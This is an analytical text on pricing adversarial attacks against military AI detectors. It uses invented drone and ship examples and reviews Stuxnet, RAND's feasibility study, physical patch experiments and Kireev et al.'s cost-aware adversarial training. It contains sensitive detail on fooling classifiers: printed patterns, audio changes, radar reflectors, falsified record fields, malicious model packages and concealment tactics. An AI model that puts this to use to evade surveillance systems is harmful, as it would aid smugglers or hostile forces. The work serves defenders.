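Researchers disagree about how much wargames can contribute. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, expects them to help estimate an operation's chance of success and explain why states choose to attack or defend. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, is doubtful. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's annual defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said the organisers did not collect that information, because recording each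 attempt would distract the people making it, and that the exercises were too artificial to provide good data. Her objection concerns effort and the chance of success, so a game might still show which convoys matter. However, a player who risks nothing may value a convoy differently from a commander whose troops are running out of ammunition.

### What Stuxnet cost and what it was worth

Stuxnet is one of the few attacks for which a researcher has estimated both cost and value. Slayton published the estimates in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (*International Security*, 2017) and summarises them in her reply to Valeriano. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defence. Both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year.

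Skilled labour accounted for most of the cost on both sides, and the attackers' major expense was intelligence. They needed to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and such knowledge is seldom stored on a computer. Slayton gauged the programme's worth by the revenue that the United States had been willing to lose to undermine it and that Iran had been willing to lose to keep it going. An adversary's past sacrifices for a goal are often better evidence of how much it values that goal than its claims are.

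The $10 billion is the value of a year of the whole programme, but Slayton judges that Stuxnet set Iran back by less than three months. If value were proportional to time, three months would be worth about $2.5 billion. An attack costing, say, $500 million would then be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-five chance of causing that delay. Proportionality is a rough assumption, because a short delay might be worth little if Iran could soon catch up, or a great deal if it averted an Israeli air strike, which the United States wanted to prevent.

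Analysts still disagree about how much the attack achieved. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, reports that Stuxnet is believed to have destroyed more than a thousand centrifuges and delayed the programme by a year or more. By the same proportional estimate, a year's delay would be worth $10 billion, four times as much as a three-month delay. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls Stuxnet's effect meagre and even counterproductive. A buyer estimating the payoff of a future attack should expect at least as much uncertainty.

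The cost is also uncertain. Langner thought that Stuxnet would have used very little of a US budget of up to $400 million for covert action against the programme, which suggests a lower figure than Slayton's. Cluley's *Stuxnet* discusses a later claim that it cost a billion dollars. Slayton describes her own figures as order-of-magnitude estimates made in hindsight, and notes that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost. Her main finding would hold even if her cost estimate were well off, because $10 billion is ten times even the billion-dollar claim.

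Valeriano objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that one case cannot show how attack and defence compare in general. He also thinks the payoff deserves more attention than the costs. Slayton replies that she chose Stuxnet because it was influential, and that she made the same point about payoff in her article: leaders were unlikely to focus on costs when the programme was worth so much more. The case shows that the buyer of a military model cannot safely rely on a high attack cost alone, because an attack that costs hundreds of millions of dollars can still be worthwhile for an adversary with enough at stake.

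### The value of an attack that works more than once

Stuxnet was built for one target, but the netting pattern can keep hiding trucks until the army notices and retrains the model. Schechter and Smith worked out what such a reusable attack is worth to a thief who commits what they call serial theft, robbing one victim after another.

Let *V* be the payoff from one success and *p* the chance of success, as before. Let *r* be the chance that a use leads to punishment, and *F* the size of the punishment in money. One use then brings an expected gain of

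*pV* − *rF*.

Now let *q* be the exposure probability. With probability 1 − *q* the attack survives a use, and the thief is back where he started, holding an attack that still works. If *E* is the expected value of the attack before its next use, then

*E* = (*pV* − *rF*) + (1 − *q*)*E*.

Moving the last term to the left gives *qE* = *pV* − *rF*, and so

*E* = (*pV* − *rF*) / *q*.

The attack's expected worth to the adversary is the expected gain per use minus the expected punishment, all divided by the exposure probability *q*. Dividing by *q* means multiplying by 1/*q*, the average number of uses before the repair. An attack with a 2% exposure probability lasts 50 uses on average, including the one that exposes it.

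The formula assumes that the thief never runs out of equally attractive targets, that the probabilities stay the same, and that money next year is worth as much as money today. Schechter and Smith drop the first two assumptions in a longer version, which adds up the expected gain from each successive target, weighted by the chance that the attack still works by then. In that version, the thief continues as long as the next theft has a positive expected gain, regardless of the development cost, which he has already spent. An adversary that can choose when to attack will target the most valuable loads first, so a calculation based on the average truck may underestimate what the attack is worth.

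Netting costs money each time, so the army also subtracts the cost per use, *c*:

*E* = (*pV* − *c* − *rF*) / *q*.

In the invented case, a saved vehicle is worth $200,000 and the pattern works half the time, which makes $100,000 per use. Netting costs $5,000, leaving $95,000. The army sets the punishment at zero because the two sides are already fighting. With an exposure probability of 2%, the attack is worth

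$95,000 / 0.02 = $4.75 million.

This is more than the $2 million development cost, and the adversary can expect to come out $2.75 million ahead. It could still lose money, because it needs 22 uses, each worth $95,000, to recover that cost, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the army repairs the model before then.

The army can halve the attack's value to the adversary by doubling the probability of exposure. Halving the attack's success rate reduces its value by slightly more than half, because the adversary still pays for netting when the pattern fails.

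| Invented case | Net gain per use | Expected uses | Value of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $95,000 | 50 | $4,750,000 |
| Exposure probability of 4% | $95,000 | 25 | $2,375,000 |
| Success rate of 25% | $45,000 | 50 | $2,250,000 |
| Both changes | $45,000 | 25 | $1,125,000 |

Only the combination brings the value below $2 million. With the success rate unchanged, the exposure probability would have to exceed 4.75%.

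The army can work towards that target without making the model harder to fool. Suppose analysts look at a random 5% of the pictures the model leaves unmarked, and when one of them contains a disguised truck, they recognise the pattern and have the model repaired 40% of the time. This gives the exposure probability of 2%. If they look at 12% of the pictures, it rises to 4.8% and the attack is worth slightly less than it costs to develop. The analysts would also find some of the trucks in time to act, which lowers the success rate. Schechter and Smith recommend customised detection tools over products on general sale, because a thief can buy the product and practise avoiding it. The army should likewise keep its checking methods secret.

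This thin margin would not last. If the development cost halves every eight months, as the army assumes, it will be $1 million after eight months, and the exposure probability must then exceed 9.5%. After sixteen months, it must exceed 19%, even if the adversary's payoff stays the same. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI is likely to make cyber operations more efficient but not more effective, which in this calculation means a lower cost for the same payoff.

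The formula also reduces how much the army needs to know about the payoff. At the original exposure probability, the attack pays if a saved vehicle is worth more than $90,000. The experts therefore only have to agree on whether a vehicle is worth more than that, rather than on an exact figure. A loaded military truck probably is.

### Judging the whole fleet

Schechter and Smith wrote about packaged systems, which are products that many organisations install in identical form. They warn that an organisation isn't safe just because developing an attack would cost more than a thief could steal from that organisation. The development cost has to exceed the total he could steal from every organisation with the same product.

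A model copied onto every drone in an army is a packaged system. Suppose ten brigades fly the drones and each faces a tenth of the 50 expected uses. A brigade that considered only its own sector would value the attack at $475,000, far below the $2 million cost, and wrongly conclude that no adversary would attempt it. All ten brigades could make the same mistake. If the supplier also sells the model to allied armies, the total should include what an adversary could gain against them.

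The fleet also has an advantage, because if one brigade discovers an attack, its report can protect all the others. Schechter and Smith argue that organisations known for sharing information about attacks are less attractive targets. For the army, this depends on how quickly it can put a new model on every drone after a brigade reports an attack.

**Patch speed.** The basic formula assumes that the attack stops working as soon as the defender discovers it. Retraining, testing and loading a new model take time, and the adversary can keep using the pattern meanwhile. If it makes *u* uses a day and the repair takes *T* days, the value becomes

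*E* = (*pV* − *c* − *rF*) × (1/*q* + *uT*).

If the adversary uses the attack twice a day and the repair takes 30 days (both figures are invented), it gets 60 more uses after discovery. This raises the total from 50 to 110 and the value from $4.75 million to $10.45 million. Warning analysts on the day of discovery would reduce the adversary's gain even before the new model is ready.

**Secrecy.** An adversary can pay for a lower exposure probability. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, whose designers disguised the damage as ordinary reliability problems. In the example, the adversary might spend another $2 million on a pattern that looks like standard camouflage netting and halves the exposure probability to 1%. The attack would then be worth $9.5 million and cost $4 million to develop,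 for a profit of $5.5 million instead of $2.75 million. Restraint also helps keep an attack secret. According to The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction*, the documentary *Zero Days* includes the accusation that Israel gave Stuxnet away by using it too aggressively.

**Attacking everywhere at once.** Schechter and Smith also consider parallel theft, in which the thief automates the attack and hits many victims before anyone can repair the product. The exposure probability then hardly matters. The limit comes from the risk of losing everything, since every extra victim adds to the loot but also to the chance that the police catch the thief and recover it all. If every victim holds the same loot *L* and adds the same risk *m*, an attack on *n* victims has an expected profit of

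(1 − *nm*) × *nL*.

The thief's expected profit is largest when *n* is about 1/(2*m*). At a risk of 1% per victim, he does best with 50 victims and expects a profit of 25*L*. At 0.1%, he does best with 500 victims and expects 250*L*. Schechter and Smith conclude that identical defences are dangerous, because a thief who has got past one takes very little extra risk by trying the same method on the next. They recommend a variety of customised systems and compare this with the different defences that animal species have evolved. An army could put two or three different models on its drones, but the benefit would be smaller if a pattern that defeats one model often defeats the others.

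In war, a parallel attack could be worse than in their model. A thief has to collect and sell the loot, which gives the police time to recover it, but an adversary that has moved 300 trucks to the front overnight already has its payoff, and no later repair can undo that. At $95,000 each, those trucks would be worth $28.5 million.

**Saving the attack.** An adversary may therefore keep a working pattern unused until the opening of a war, when each hidden vehicle is worth most. The risk is that the supplier may retrain the model for unrelated reasons and stop the pattern from working, perhaps without the adversary finding out. If the chance of this is 5% a month, the pattern has a 54% chance of surviving for a year. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if the attack will be worth at least 1.85 times as much in the war as it is today, which could easily be true on the first night of an invasion.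 Bellovin, in *The Economics of Cyberwar*, suggests that a well-resourced attacker could adapt its methods to changes in the target if its intelligence were good enough to detect them. Frequent, unannounced retraining makes that harder. The army should also be careful when interpreting a peacetime record that shows no attacks, since an adversary that is saving its attack would not appear in it.

Before a war starts, the punishment term may be above zero, because states can suffer retaliation. According to the Cato Institute, Stuxnet prompted Iran to launch waves of cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco. A state considering a peacetime attack on the army's drones would have to account for that kind of response.

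### Adversaries who want something other than profit

Schechter and Smith assume that thieves are rational in the limited sense that they do not carry out attacks they expect to lose money on. Schechter and Smith expressly exclude terrorists. Terrorists can spread the cost of an attack over many victims just as thieves can, but they benefit from the damage itself, whether or not they steal anything. They are also likely to believe they have less to lose if caught.

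The assumption doesn't fit many military adversaries either. Kollars lists loyalty to a country, money, revenge, activism and fun among the motives of people who break into computer systems. An armed group might attack the drone model to embarrass the army. That motive doesn't make the group irrational in the ordinary sense, but the truck's $200,000 value may have little to do with the group's decision.

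Publicity changes the calculation most, because an attacker who wants attention also wants exposure. The formula assumes that the adversary stops gaining once the attack is exposed, but a group that plans to post a video of its trucks driving past a drone unnoticed starts gaining only when people find out. Increasing the exposure probability, which worked well against a profit-seeking adversary, does nothing to deter this one. If the group intends to use the attack once and then publicise it, the army can leave out repeated uses and return to the simple comparison. One use costs $2,005,000 and works half the time, so the video would have to be worth more than $4.01 million to the group for the attack to be worthwhile. The army cannot look up the price of a propaganda success, but it can ask whether the group has ever spent close to that amount on one.

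Revenge may also have limits. *Forecasting Iranian Government Responses to Cyberattacks* (2022) predicts that Iranian cyber retaliation will be mostly symbolic, proportionate and carried out through third parties. A state that wants a proportionate response has no use for the most damaging attack available, and it can make the same point through many different targets and methods. But this forecast covers only one government, and a group that has just lost its leader in a drone strike may want to attack the drones in particular in revenge.

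The comparison of cost with budget still applies to such adversaries, since it does not depend on what they want. They also have to choose among methods. Chen (2014) uses this kind of reasoning in *Cyberterrorism After Stuxnet* to explain why terrorists had not carried out a major cyberattack. He argues that they have ample motive and opportunity and at least modest means, but that the costs and benefits do not favour cyberattacks, even after Stuxnet. He adds that cyberattacks could become more likely in the long term if costs change. Attack costs are falling, so his conclusion may not hold for long.

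The army can use this argument without knowing what a headline is worth to the armed group. If a roadside bomb and a defeated drone model would bring the same headline, the group has good reason to choose whichever costs less.

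## Checking for cheaper ways to get the same effect

The netting pattern is worth $4.75 million to an adversary that has no other way of getting trucks past the drones. Most adversaries have other ways, such as hanging ordinary camouflage nets, jamming the drones' radio links, hacking the computers that receive their pictures, or shooting them down. If some trucks already get through by these means, attacking the model is worth only as much as the additional trucks it gets through.

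The next best method is the most rewarding other way for the adversary to get the same military effect. Let *g* be the net gain from one use of the attack (*pV* − *c*, with punishment still at zero) and *b* the net gain from one use of the next best method. While the pattern works, the adversary gains *g* − *b* more per use than it otherwise would. Once the army repairs the model, the adversary goes back to the other method and the difference disappears. With an exposure probability of *q*, the attack is worth developing only if

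*D* < (*g* − *b*) / *q*.

If the adversary has no alternative, *b* is zero and the test is the same as before.

The army in this hypothetical case lists its alternatives. All the figures are invented, and a truck that gets through is still worth $200,000.

| Method | Success rate | Cost per use | Net gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | 50% | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Ordinary camouflage net | 30% | $3,000 | $57,000 |
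| Jamming the radio link | 60% | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| Shooting down the drone | 80% | $130,000 | $30,000 |

The ordinary camouflage net is the next best method, even though jamming and shooting get more trucks through. The pattern's advantage over the net is $38,000 per use, or $1.9 million over the fifty expected uses. Because the pattern costs $2 million to develop, an adversary with nets would expect to lose $100,000 by switching to it, and this reverses the earlier conclusion.

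Only methods with the same effect belong on the list. Shooting down a drone alerts the army to activity in the area, so it is no substitute if the convoy has to arrive unnoticed. The list also depends on who the adversary is and when it acts. An armed group may not own a jammer, and a state that can hang nets in peacetime may not want to risk starting a war by shooting at a drone.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, apply a similar rule to research. They consider an attack scenario contrived if the adversary has an easier or more effective method. For example, a printed pattern on a stop sign might fool a self-driving car, but so would covering the sign with a plastic sheet or knocking it down. They concede that these cruder methods would also fool some human drivers, which may or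 may not matter to the attacker.

### RAND's comparison of methods

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND compared attacks on models with ordinary methods of hiding a valuable asset. In their scenario, an enemy tries to hide the asset from a US force that uses models to search camera pictures, radar images and intercepted speech. The team concluded that attacks on models pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because they are hard to design and deploy, and other methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

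One experiment measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The team trained a small neural network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network classified 73% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The team then attacked it by changing pixels digitally, using five different levels of knowledge about the network.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy |
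|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 65 points |
| The training data and the model's design | 63 points |
| The training data only | 57 points |
| The design only | 58 points |
| None of these | 55 points |

An attacker without inside knowledge had to collect pictures, guess the design and train a stand-in model. This took much more work but still cut the accuracy to 18%, compared with 8% for an attacker with a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attack worked so well because the pictures in this collection are very alike, which makes a good stand-in easy to train. They blurred the attacker's training pictures to make them less similar to the defender's, but the accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. If the vehicle model behaves similarly, secrecy will raise the adversary's development cost without much reducing its chance of success.

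Researchers also tried keeping spare models in case the enemy stole the one in use. They divided the training data among three models, which left each one weaker than a single model trained on all the data. Under an attack without inside knowledge, the three models scored only 10% to 12%, so the precaution made that attack more effective.

For the camera test, a drone filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns. The team had complete knowledge of the three models it attacked, and digital versions of the patterns had reduced detection almost to zero. At about 100 feet, the printed versions confused the models, which could detect one Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimated that at realistic surveillance distances a pattern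 would have to be at least as large as a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

They also calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still leave the vehicle visible about once every 3.3 seconds. As they note, this assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. The vehicle could therefore stay hidden for much longer.

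The audio test used a model that identifies speakers and Mandarin recordings of 100 people. The team compared a sophisticated attack, which adds calculated noise listeners cannot hear, with three simple changes to the recording.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

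The sampling rate is the number of sound measurements in each second of a recording. Lowering it by just 10% seriously reduced the model's accuracy, yet listeners did not notice the change. Two of the simple methods therefore beat the sophisticated one without needing a copy of the model, but they are easier to detect. When the team plotted the recordings by their statistical features, the simple changes formed clearly separate groups, while the calculated noise was much harder to tell from normal speech. Over repeated use, a crude method with a higher success rate could be worth less because the defender discovers it sooner.

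For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, pieces of metal about a foot wide that return a strong echo. It scored the model by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well the model locates vehicles and identifies their types. The score fell from 57 to 32 when reflectors were placed at the centre of the vehicles, but did not change when they were scattered at random. After the team retrained the model on vehicles with reflectors, the score recovered to 56. A reflector also makes a bright spot that may prompt someone to look closer. Radar transmitters that send false signals might hide a vehicle from people as well as from models, and Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for an enemy with such equipment to try to fool only the model.

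Their main proposal for defence is to combine sensors, since a printed pattern on a vehicle would not fool a radar. They warn against settling disagreements between sensors by majority vote, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, discarding the record of her movements each time.

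### How far the RAND results apply

The study covered only attacks that hide things. It left out decoys, which waste analysts' time on false alarms, and attacks that alter pictures inside the defender's network. A simple method that works best for hiding a truck may work poorly for creating fifty fake trucks.

The models were small or public, and none was built for the test site. None of the three camera models had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building. Hartnett and colleagues defend using such models by arguing that many users will take a ready-made model and adapt it only slightly. They make no claims about models that a supplier has carefully optimised for one setting, which is what the army is buying. They also describe some of their evaluations as qualitative and say they did not explore the possible conditions systematically. Their paper calls the printed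 patterns "entirely ineffective", which is stronger than the RAND report's account of the confusion at 100 feet.

The audio comparison is the least fair to the sophisticated attack. Carlini and Wagner designed that attack to make a model transcribe speech wrongly, and it succeeded every time in RAND's own check. The team then tested it on a different task, speaker identification, partly because the attack failed when played over the air, which made its perfect transcription results less relevant. By the time of the report, other researchers had built FAKEBOB, an attack specifically for speaker recognition. It needed no copy of the model and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time over the air, though in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues thought audio attacks could be approaching operational use, so their general conclusion is weaker for audio than for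 cameras.

The report also gives success rates but not prices, so a buyer still has to supply the costs to complete the comparison. It recommends that the Department of Defense estimate what each action would cost an adversary.

### Newer tests of printed patterns

The limit of about 100 feet matters most to the army, because its drones may fly higher. An experiment from before the RAND report suggests that the limit does not always hold. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on and around real cars, then photographed them from a tenth-floor balcony at about 40 metres (130 feet) and from a drone at 60 metres (200 feet). In their examples, the model's confidence score for the car fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40, below the minimum of 0.5 they had set for reporting a car.

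Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that patterns reduced average confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level at the same two heights. This paper and Du and colleagues' should probably count as one experiment, because Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and the sites and pattern sizes match. Some of the reductions are also too small to hide a car. If a car normally scores 0.9, a fall to 20% of that hides it, but a fall to 75% leaves it at 0.68, where the model would still report it.

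Du's team probably did better than RAND's partly because it knew more about the setting. Both teams had full knowledge of the model, but Du's team designed each pattern using pictures of the street or car park where it would be tested, taken from the test height. RAND's team used public picture collections that differed from the desert. An adversary that hides trucks on its own roads can photograph those roads in advance, so Du's conditions may be closer to the army's case if the drones keep to predictable heights.

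Height also affects how many camera pixels cover the pattern, which is the more basic factor. With a better camera, the model should see more detail from higher up, and a pattern should work from higher up too. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested the effect of height in simulation with a printable decal on a vehicle's roof. Against one model that labels every pixel, the decal worked 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres, and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The steep fall begins at about 30 metres, close to RAND's 100 feet.

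Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the experiment cannot show whether printing weakened the attack. They say nobody should cite the 13.3% as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

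In their simulation, between half and nine tenths of the decal's apparent success against models that draw boxes around vehicles came from having any object of that size on the roof. The optimised design never added more than 2.6 percentage points to the success rate of a control decal, the next best method. An adversary facing one of those models would have had little reason to pay for the design.

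Other recent papers make larger claims for camouflage. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that adversarial clothing made eight different models worse at detecting people from drones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its vehicle patterns also work on unfamiliar models and in the physical world. But physical tests vary considerably. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars in its physical test, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which uses a fixed palette like that of ordinary camouflage, explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth.

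This newer work neither confirms nor overturns the RAND result for cameras, and it does not cover radar or speech. For the army, the best evidence is a test with its own camera at the heights where it operates. The 50% success rate in the example applies only at the heights where the red team flew.

### Hacking the software around the model

An adversary with access to the army's computers could delete the model's marks before the analysts see them, and so wouldn't need a pattern. In the Sandia survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) write that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. They take this judgement from a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues and do not measure it themselves.

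Their examples show that an attacker has many routes. A supplier may start from a public model that contains malicious code. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 such models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and they were still finding them a year later. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a false package with the same name as one used by PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The installation program installed the false package instead of the real one, and the false package then collected user names and private files. An intruder could also change the model's internal values, or tamper with the software that prepares each picture before the model processes it.

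Smith and Ingram add the condition that the attacker already has access. Getting access to a military system may be most of the expense, so the army should include it when pricing this alternative and divide it by the number of trucks one intrusion could hide. The army should not enter a large one-off cost in the table above as if the attacker paid it again for each use.

RAND's team did not study attacks by intruders who alter pictures, partly because such an intruder could also do something more destructive. Smith and Ingram still expect intruders to take an interest in the model's output. Whether an adversary alters the output or shuts the system down probably depends on how long it wants the effect to last. The army would notice a dead video feed within minutes, but might not notice for months that a few trucks were missing from the results. A patient state could therefore gain more from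 quietly changing the output.

AI that helps an adversary search for patterns may also help it break into the ground station. Both methods could then become cheaper, so falling costs do not necessarily make the attack on the model the better option.

### When the alternative disappears

A cheap alternative means that the model is not the weakest point in the army's defences, but the mission can still fail. In the example, the adversary leaves the model alone because ordinary nets already get 15 of every 50 trucks through, although the pattern would get 25 through. If the army can tolerate only five, its reconnaissance system has failed even though nobody is attacking the model.

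The army will try to counter the nets. Suppose the supplier trains the model to recognise netted trucks by their shadows and wheel tracks, and the nets' success rate falls to 10%. Their gain after costs drops to $17,000 per use, which makes jamming the next best method at $45,000. The pattern's advantage over the next best method rises to $50,000 per use, or $2.5 million over fifty uses, so the pattern is once again worth developing. Its advantage rises again each time the army closes off the next best method.

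| Best remaining alternative | Pattern's advantage per use | Advantage over 50 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary net | $38,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Jamming | $50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Shooting down the drone | $65,000 | $3,250,000 |
| None | $95,000 | $4,750,000 |

The army should still counter the nets, since it wants to find those trucks. But it should repeat the calculation whenever it improves another defence, and look for measures that also work against the pattern. For instance, doubling the exposure probability to 4% would halve the pattern's advantage over jamming to $1.25 million, and the adversary would again have no reason to develop it.

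Because the margin is so thin, the army also needs to know precisely how well the alternative works. If the ordinary net succeeds slightly less than 29% of the time instead of 30%, the pattern is worth developing. A trial with 100 netted trucks would measure the success rate only to within about nine percentage points. Measuring it to within one point would take roughly 8,000 trials, far more than any army is likely to run for a camouflage net. The army also has little time, because at the assumed halving time the development cost will fall below $1.9 million in about 18 days.

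## Building cost and gain into the robustness test

So far the army has tested its model first and worked out the costs afterwards, using one pattern that its red team happened to find. If every change an adversary can make to an input has a known price, a program can search for the cheapest change that fools the model, so the test gives the cost per use directly. Kireev and colleagues built a test of this kind for tabular data (records with named fields, such as a card payment with an amount, a card type and a device).

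### Two kinds of adversary

Let *x* be the record that the adversary would like to get past the model, *x′* a falsified version of it, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) the price of turning one into the other. A budget-limited adversary looks for any *x′* that the model misclassifies, subject to

*c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *B*.

This is the usual research measure, with distance replaced by price. The change matters when the fields hold different kinds of data. For example, there is no obvious distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but a fraudster knows what it costs to make one look like the other.

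An adversary that follows only this rule would spend $50 to get a $20 payment through. A profit-limited adversary attacks only if the payoff from that record, *V*(*x*), exceeds the cost by at least a margin *τ*:

*V*(*x*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *τ*.

If falsifying the record doesn't change its payoff, this is the same as

*c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *V*(*x*) − *τ*.

The spending limit now depends on the record. With a margin of $10, the adversary would spend up to $190 on a $200 payment and up to $1,990 on a $2,000 payment.

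The two limits can give very different results. In one experiment, Kireev and colleagues attacked models that tell automated Twitter accounts from human ones. They assumed the adversary could buy likes, retweets and older accounts on illegal markets. With $1,000 to spend on each account, the adversary succeeded 80% of the time, on average across three types of model. When each attack had to at least break even, the adversary succeeded only 22% of the time. The payoff was in effect a dollar per follower, and most accounts had too few followers to be worth the expense.

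Both formulas count only the price of the changes. Kireev and colleagues let the adversary submit any record to the model and see its score for free. Their test therefore gives the cost per use for an adversary that already has this access, and a buyer has to add the cost of developing the attack.

### Searching for the cheapest change

The search treats every possible version of a record as a point on a map. A line joins two points if the versions differ in one field, and its length is the cost of changing that field. The cost of a falsified record is the length of the shortest route to it from the original. A record with many fields has too many versions to list, so the program generates only those the search reaches. It also has to divide continuous values such as income into steps, so it can miss a lower-cost attack that lies between two steps.

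At each point, the program considers every change to a single field and picks the one that improves the score most per dollar. If *v* is the current version, *t* is a possible next one and *f* is the model's confidence in the answer the adversary wants, it picks the *t* with the largest value of

(*f*(*t*) − *f*(*v*)) / *c*(*v*, *t*).

It repeats this until the model gives the wrong answer or the money runs out.

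This quick search does not always find the cheapest attack. A slower method examines versions in order of total price, so the first one that fools the model is the cheapest possible for a given list of prices and steps. A red team's success gives only an upper bound on that minimum. On card payments, the quick search typically found an attack at the minimum price, but the attacks it found cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. For a few records they cost more than 100 times the minimum, so a buyer who relied on the quick search would badly overestimate the cost of attacking those records.

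### Training the model against each adversary

In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly searches for the most damaging change within the adversary's limit and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. The map search is too slow for this because a single attack can require running the model thousands of times. Kireev and colleagues use a faster approximation that allows impossible values, such as half Android and half iPhone. For each field with fixed categories, it uses the lowest price of any change to that field. The approximation therefore includes every change the adversary could afford, along with some it couldn't make.

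A defender who expects a budget-limited adversary trains the model with the same limit, *B*, for every record. If the adversary is profit-limited, the defender instead sets each record's limit to *V*(*x*) − *τ*, or to zero if that is negative, so the most valuable records get the most protection.

Before training anything, Kireev and colleagues checked the much simpler defence of removing every field that the adversary can change. A model without those fields cannot be attacked in this way, so adversarial training is useful only if it preserves more accuracy than removing the fields does.

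| Data | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy without the changeable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For the Twitter accounts, removing the fields barely reduced the model's performance, so the researchers tested adversarial training only on the other two datasets. One contains about 600,000 card payments. They priced a false device at 10 cents, a new email domain at 20 cents and a different type of card at $20. The other contains about 300,000 loan applications, where most prices ranged from 10 cents for a trivial detail to $1,000 for a fake diploma, for example. Without any defence, the average successful attack earned a profit of roughly $10 to $125 on a payment, depending on the model, and $400,000 to $600,000 on a loan.

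Training with a fixed budget worked well against an adversary with that budget, which had to spend more than the defender had assumed to make much profit. It worked less well against a profit-limited adversary. On card payments it helped, but training against a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that removing the fields was the better choice. On home loans it made little difference, and training against a budget of $4,000 could even raise the adversary's average profit. A fraudster would spend far more than $4,000 to obtain a large loan.

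Part of that rise may come from Kireev and colleagues averaging profit over successful attacks only. If training stops attacks on small loans but not on large ones, the average goes up even when the adversary makes less in total. Even so, the defender has given up some accuracy, and the most valuable targets are still exposed.

Training with a separate limit for each record did better. On home loans, a model trained to stop only attacks worth more than $1 million in profit cut the attack success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Models trained this way also held up about as well against budget-limited adversaries as models trained specifically to resist them. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training when the defender doesn't know which adversary to expect.

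### An example with ship records

Suppose the same country's navy wants a model to pick out ships that may be smuggling arms. Each record combines what the ship declares and broadcasts with what coastal radar measures. The model flags any ship with a suspicion score above 0.50, and it gives one small coastal cargo ship a score of 0.85. The smuggler can falsify four fields in the ship's record. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the total reduction in the score is the sum of the reductions from each falsified field.

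| Falsified field | Price | Reduction in score | Reduction per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared destination | $200 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Cargo papers | $2,000 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Broadcast route | $8,000 | 0.24 | 0.030 |
| Registration | $20,000 | 0.38 | 0.019 |

The quick search selects changes to the destination, then the papers, then the route, which lower the smuggler's score to 0.41 for $10,200. The exhaustive search finds that changing only the papers and the route is enough, lowering the score to 0.46 for $10,000.

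Now suppose a fishing boat and a container ship have the same score and prices. A smuggler with a budget of $9,000 per voyage cannot get any of the three ships past the model. A smuggler who wants a profit of at least $5,000 decides separately for each ship.

| Ship | Payoff | Spending limit | Worth attacking at $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | $12,000 | $7,000 | No |
| Coaster | $40,000 | $35,000 | Yes |
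| Container ship | $500,000 | $495,000 | Yes |

If the navy trained the model to withstand $35,000 of falsification on every ship, the model would have to ignore all four fields, because falsifying them all costs only $30,200. With a separate limit for each ship, the model has to ignore all four only for the coaster and the container ship, and rely on radar measurements such as length and speed instead. For fishing boats, it can still use the route and the registration, which are too expensive for smugglers using those boats to falsify.

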